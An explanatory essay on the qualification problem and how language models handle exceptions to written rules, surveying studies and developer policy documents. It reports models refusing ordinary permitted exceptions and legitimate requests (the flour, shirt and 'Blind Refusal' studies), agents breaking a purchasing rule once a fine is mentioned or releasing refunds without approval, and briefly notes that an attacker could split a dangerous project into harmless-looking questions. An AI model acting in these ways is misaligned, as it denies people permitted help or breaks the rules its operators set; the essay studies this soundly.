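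Sergot and colleagues found a case that the drafters of the Nationality Act don't seem to have considered. Suppose an abandoned baby becomes a citizen because nobody knows who her parents are. Years later, someone identifies both parents, and neither was a citizen or settled in the country when she was born. A program that follows the default then withdraws its conclusion that she is a citizen, because the contrary has been shown. Nonmonotonic reasoning should work this way for a prediction about an engine, but here it could take away citizenship that the girl has had all her life. Sergot and colleagues found nothing in the Act that settles her status.

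## Language models: do they supply the exceptions nobody wrote down?

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing mentions a great many of the things that stop engines, so the model can draw on them without being given a list. If you write to a current model that a child has just pushed a potato into your tailpipe, its reply will probably warn you that the car may not start. A planner can produce that warning only if its author has included potatoes in its rules.

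So a language model might avoid the qualification problem in roughly the way people seem to, by recognising an exception when it turns up, without a stored clause. The potato in the tailpipe is weak evidence for this, because it is a stock example that appears in the text models learn from. The question also mentioned the potato, whereas an assistant often has to think of the obstacle without being told about it.

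*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk. Presumably they had all learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but they didn't use that fact. We therefore can't infer from a model's general knowledge that it will notice an exception when it matters.

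### Two errors

Suppose a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and tells you not to pay more than $10. You could miss an exception your friend would have wanted and come home without flour because it cost $10.01. You could also invent an exception your friend would reject, and pay $25 because you think the cake is important.

A model can avoid overspending completely by never going over a limit, even when it should, or avoid coming home without flour by always ignoring limits, even when it shouldn't. A test with only one kind of case therefore can't distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit.

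### Flour for a birthday cake

The flour is one of ten scenarios that DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put to 303 people in the United States and 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each scenario had a policy and six versions of a breach, making 60 versions in total. In the flour scenario, the price ranged from $10.01 to $25. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario, so about 50 people answered each version. The models answered each version between 5 and 1,000 times, depending partly on what they cost to run. Both the people and the models had to answer yes or no.

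When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 percent of people bought it. Most also accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although the policy required returns to be in their original condition, and 79.1 percent gave food stamps to a family whose monthly income was one dollar over the limit. People were more willing to make an exception when the breach was small. For a pizza chain that delivers within ten miles, 59.6 percent accepted a customer who was a hundredth of a mile outside the radius, but 90.6 percent refused one who was 15 miles outside it.

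The models usually refused, no matter how small the breach was. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the disagreement in close cases. A model that always delivered the pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the radius would make the same choice as most people, but its refusal rate would be about 40 percentage points below theirs. This doesn't explain the disagreement over the flour, where people were nearly unanimous.

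DiSorbo and colleagues then tried three remedies, telling models to decide by consequences, by duty or by good character, but the models mostly kept refusing. GPT-4o declined to spend the extra cent under all three. Its reason when deciding by consequences was that the friend might be upset, and when deciding by good character, that overspending would be a small breach of integrity. It could evidently reason in the style of each theory, but it used that reasoning to defend the same answer.

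Making GPT-4o-mini reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

The third remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Some models learned from people's yes or no answers, and others from the answers together with people's explanations. These are the average gaps from human refusal rates, in percentage points:

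| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

According to the abstract, explanations were critical. The table supports that for GPT-4o, but Gemini did slightly better without them. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, leaving four scenarios for the plain answers and the same four plus the flour scenario for the explanations.

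The last row matters most for the qualification problem. After training on one scenario, a model also moved closer to people's answers in the others, so it had learned more than a list of exceptions to one policy. To check whether the models had simply learned to say yes more often, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the sizes of the breaches. The fine-tuned models matched people much better with the sizes in their true order, so they had picked up something about how much a breach matters.

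But an average gap doesn't show which of the two errors remains. A model might still be too strict about the torn shirt and too generous about $25 flour.

It is also unclear whether every refusal was an error. The people in the study hadn't set any of these policies. A friend would almost certainly forgive the extra cent, but a bank that refuses loans to anyone with a credit score below 580 may want its staff to refuse someone with 579. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences. A real assistant in the shop could also message the friend, which the experiment didn't allow.

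### When people would break the rule

An earlier test separated the two errors more clearly. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short stories about three rules. Two were familiar rules against cutting in line and damaging a neighbour's property. The third, from an imaginary summer camp, banned "cannonballing" into the pool, either because the splashes would ruin children's art or because the noise would distract them. The researchers invented this rule, so its exceptions could not have been in any model's training data.

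People drew fine distinctions. About 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, but fewer than 5 percent would let someone skip a line because his flight left in three hours. Seventy percent would let a child cannonball into the pool to escape a bee.

The models of the time did badly. The researchers scored them with F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed exceptions and false ones. Random guessing scored 49 and InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 54. InstructGPT made 98.5 percent of its errors by sticking to the rule when it should have allowed an exception. ALBERT-xxlarge, an older model, allowed every breach, so it made only the opposite error.

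Jin and colleagues then led InstructGPT through a series of questions about the purpose of the rule and about who would gain or lose if someone broke it. This raised its score to 64 and made its errors more balanced. But it answered the question about purpose worst, scoring below random guessing. When it explained its verdicts, it sometimes banned cannonballing when there was no art class to disturb. Such poor performance on purpose is a serious weakness if exceptions depend on the rationale behind a rule, as Väyrynen argues.

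*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that 19 of 22 models favoured keeping the rule in a set of basic scenarios, and that most developers' newer models favoured it more strongly than their older ones. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking the rule. These models therefore respond to circumstances, but a shift towards breaking a rule is an improvement only where the circumstances justify it.

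A model can also recognise a reason against a rule and keep to the rule anyway. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested models with requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models in 18 configurations refused 75.4 percent of 14,650 such requests, although none raised a separate safety concern. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5 percent of cases, but this didn't reliably lead them to help.

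Pattison concludes that the models' refusals are detached from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. That seems right for the cases he wrote, where the reason against the rule was real, but in ordinary use a model has only the user's claim that such a reason exists.

### Birds that don't fly

A model that reads rules too strictly may be treating "shirts must be in their original condition" as a universal statement that a single exception refutes. Researchers have tested this with generic sentences such as "birds fly".

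Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, gave seven models generic sentences, most of which the models had first accepted as true. They then mentioned an exception, such as "penguins don't fly", and asked whether the generic sentence was true. Agreement fell significantly for every model. It fell to zero for four of them on an abstract version of the test, which used sentences like "birds have property P".

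Leidinger and colleagues describe this as matching human nonmonotonic reasoning, but their results seem to point the other way. They note that people still believe birds fly after hearing about penguins. You would expect someone to give up the generic if they had read it as "all birds fly".

Strict reading doesn't fully explain the drop in agreement either, because agreement also fell after a supporting example such as "owls fly" and after irrelevant remarks about hoes. Perhaps the models responded to a repeated question as if it meant their first answer was wrong.

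Somewhat newer models apply default rules well in simple puzzles. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference, including the Nixon case and the rule that defaults about penguins override defaults about birds. Some versions used made-up words, so a model had only the premises to work out whether Sue the "zarpie" lives in the ocean. On the 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 96 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

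But the models had trouble distinguishing a reasonable inference from a certain one. For the simplest pattern, the 28 models were right 80.5 percent of the time when asked whether they could defeasibly infer the conclusion. When asked whether the same conclusion followed deductively, which it did not, they were right only 25 percent of the time. Either they read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or they tended to say yes.

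Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average among the models that had scored above 75 percent. In some transcripts, the models treated permissible exceptions as counterexamples.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can apply default rules somebody has stated, which Reiter's logic could already do in 1980.

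### Missing and invented preconditions

The car wash question is a better test because the precondition is unstated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may correctly answer "drive" either because the car has to be at the car wash or because the model usually recommends driving. You can tell these apart by asking about someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, and so should walk.

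They built 100 pairs of questions on this plan. In one pair the object is a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. People checked every pair, and ten models then answered each question seven times. The main measure, selectivity, is:

S = P(demanding option | precondition applies) − P(demanding option | precondition doesn't apply)

The demanding option is the one the precondition calls for, such as driving. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, as does one that always walks. Here are some of the results:

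| | Chose the demanding option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 acted on a nonexistent precondition in nearly a fifth of trials (second column), though it would have solved the problem if judged on the first column alone. All ten models invented preconditions more often than they missed real ones. The human figures slightly overstate human performance, since Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their raters mostly agreed.

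Models still missed preconditions mainly in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. In a broader test of 14 models, accuracy on such questions averaged 61.5 percent, compared with 82 to 93 percent for other kinds of hidden precondition.

Li and colleagues also examined how seven models reached their answers, using models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that relied on this precondition would always prefer driving. Six of the seven preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always preferred driving, but even for a trip to a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly preferred walking.

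In all seven, needing the car made driving more attractive by a roughly constant amount, which a short enough distance could outweigh. This would be a sensible way to treat one of Ross's duties but not a precondition, because a car wash can't clean a car that is still at home, however convenient it is to walk.

Better instructions help less than they appear to. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on the broader test but didn't improve its selectivity, which suggests that the prompt mostly made the model more cautious. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that with one set of reasoning instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside each of two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 6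 of 20 trials with one and in none of 20 with the other.

Models also add preconditions in closed worlds, where every precondition is already listed. *ProRAC* (2025) describes tests in which the model received a full description of each action. Sometimes it failed to recognise that all the preconditions were met, and sometimes it added one of its own and declared a possible action impossible. The paper links both failures to the qualification problem. In *LLM+AL* (2025), language models translated puzzles into formal rules, and 5 of the 25 faulty rules imposed conditions that the puzzle didn't contain.

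### Agents with a written policy

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as placing orders or deleting files. Companies usually write an agent's policy in ordinary sentences and leave the agent to apply it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested twelve models on a rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to vendors with a certain environmental certificate. When the rule said "requires" and there was no competing pressure, most of the models complied every time. Telling them the penalty for a violation made all of them comply substantially less, and pressure from an employee could make a compliant agent break the rule or a non-compliant one follow it.

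The model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, so it hadn't simply overlooked it. Stating a penalty may make the fine look like an ordinary expense, worth paying if a cheaper vendor saves more than the fine. The regulator would not accept that as an exception to the rule.

Models can be too strict or too lenient. They refuse to spend one cent too much on flour, but break an environmental regulation once the fine is mentioned. Which error they make depends on wording and context that the policy's author may not have considered.

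Earlier decisions can mislead an agent too. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), small models acted as guards that decided whether to release items such as refunds. A guard first released an item that had the necessary approval, and later released a similar one that didn't. One model's summary listed manager approval for two refunds above the $200 limit, although only the earlier one had it. In terms of the reason model of precedent, the guard followed the earlier outcome and wrongly attributed the factor that had justified it to the later case.

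Sometimes better judgement wouldn't help, because the agent can't see the fact that makes the case an exception. For instance, an agent might send a file to a colleague whose access ended yesterday, when nothing in the conversation mentions the change. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a test around such cases and reviewed 600 runs by five leading models. The problem of missing facts is an old one, and the remedy is to give the agent, or a program that checks its actions, access to the records.

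### Cases nobody put in the test

Someone has to think of an exception before writing a test question about it, so the results cover only exceptions that some researcher foresaw, even if the model's developers didn't. The invented pool rule comes closest to testing a new situation, but the researchers still thought of the bee in advance.

If a model agreed with people on all of 300 cases drawn at random from some collection, you could be about 95 percent confident that it would disagree on fewer than 1 percent of the cases in that collection. The calculation doesn't cover cases from anywhere else, which is the reference class problem again. The fine-tuned models that did well on new scenarios were tested in the same format each time, with one policy, one breach and a yes or no answer.

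Agreement with people is also a less reliable standard for more unusual cases, because people disagree about them or have never considered them. Wrong answers may also be hard to notice. Brittle expert systems failed without detecting it, and a language model can do the same while giving a fluent reason, as GPT-4o did when it cited integrity in a case involving one cent.

### How developers write the rules

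Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both combine a few fixed rules with a larger body of guidance that allows exceptions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mainly on judgement. Specific rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. In an accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it wants its models to understand the reasons for the behaviour it asks for, so that they can apply broad principles to new situations. This approach is close to Väyrynen's idea of deriving exceptions from a rule's rationale, and it depends on what was InstructGPT's weakest ability.

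Anthropic reserves what it calls hard constraints for some especially high-stakes behaviour. One, Fortune (2026) reports, is never to give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. For other behaviour, Claude's constitution ranks priorities and distinguishes strong duties from weak ones, as Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

OpenAI relies more on who gave an instruction. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a hard safety boundary overrides a request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be "roasted", or insulted for fun, should generally override the default against abuse. OpenAI wants few hard rules and many defaults so that users and developers have as much freedom as safety allows.

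This is a priority ordering based on authority, as in law, and many of its exceptions come from someone entitled to make them. The model still needs judgement, since OpenAI asks it to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. A rule that no user can override may still contain exceptions in its own wording.

### Rules without exceptions

Predictability is one reason to have some rules without exceptions. A tester can ask a model for help with a bioweapon in a thousand ways and count any meaningful help as a failure. If the rule allowed help for a good enough reason, the tester would also have to judge whether each reason was good enough. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model that relies on judgement can always produce a complicated justification for a lie, and some of the staff may believe it, but that when a model crosses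 a bright line, people can agree that something has gone wrong.

Fixed rules also protect against false claims that an exception applies. Suppose someone tells a model that he works in a vaccine laboratory during an outbreak and needs to know tonight how to make the virus spread more easily so that he can test a vaccine. This could be true, but the model can't check. If 10 out of 10,000 such messages were honest, and the model judged honesty correctly 99 percent of the time, it would help about 10 honest researchers and about 100 liars. These numbers are invented, but if genuine cases are rare enough, even a very good judge of exceptions can do more harm than a rule that has none.

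Such a rule harms honest researchers, who get no help during a real outbreak. For bioweapons, a defender of the rule can plausibly reply that these researchers have colleagues and official channels, so a refusal harms them less than the same help would benefit an attacker. This argument doesn't carry over to rules in general. In one of the scenarios that DiSorbo and colleagues used, a driver is waiting at a long red light on an empty road when someone faints on the pavement ahead, and 83.3 percent of people would drive through to help. A car with an exceptionless rule would wait for green, even though the emergency is in plain view and crossing an empty junction carries little risk.

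Even the bioweapons rule requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as meaningful assistance. Explaining to a student how anthrax infects people presumably doesn't count. An attacker who can't argue for an exception can still argue that the rule doesn't apply to his question, or divide his project into twenty questions that each look harmless.
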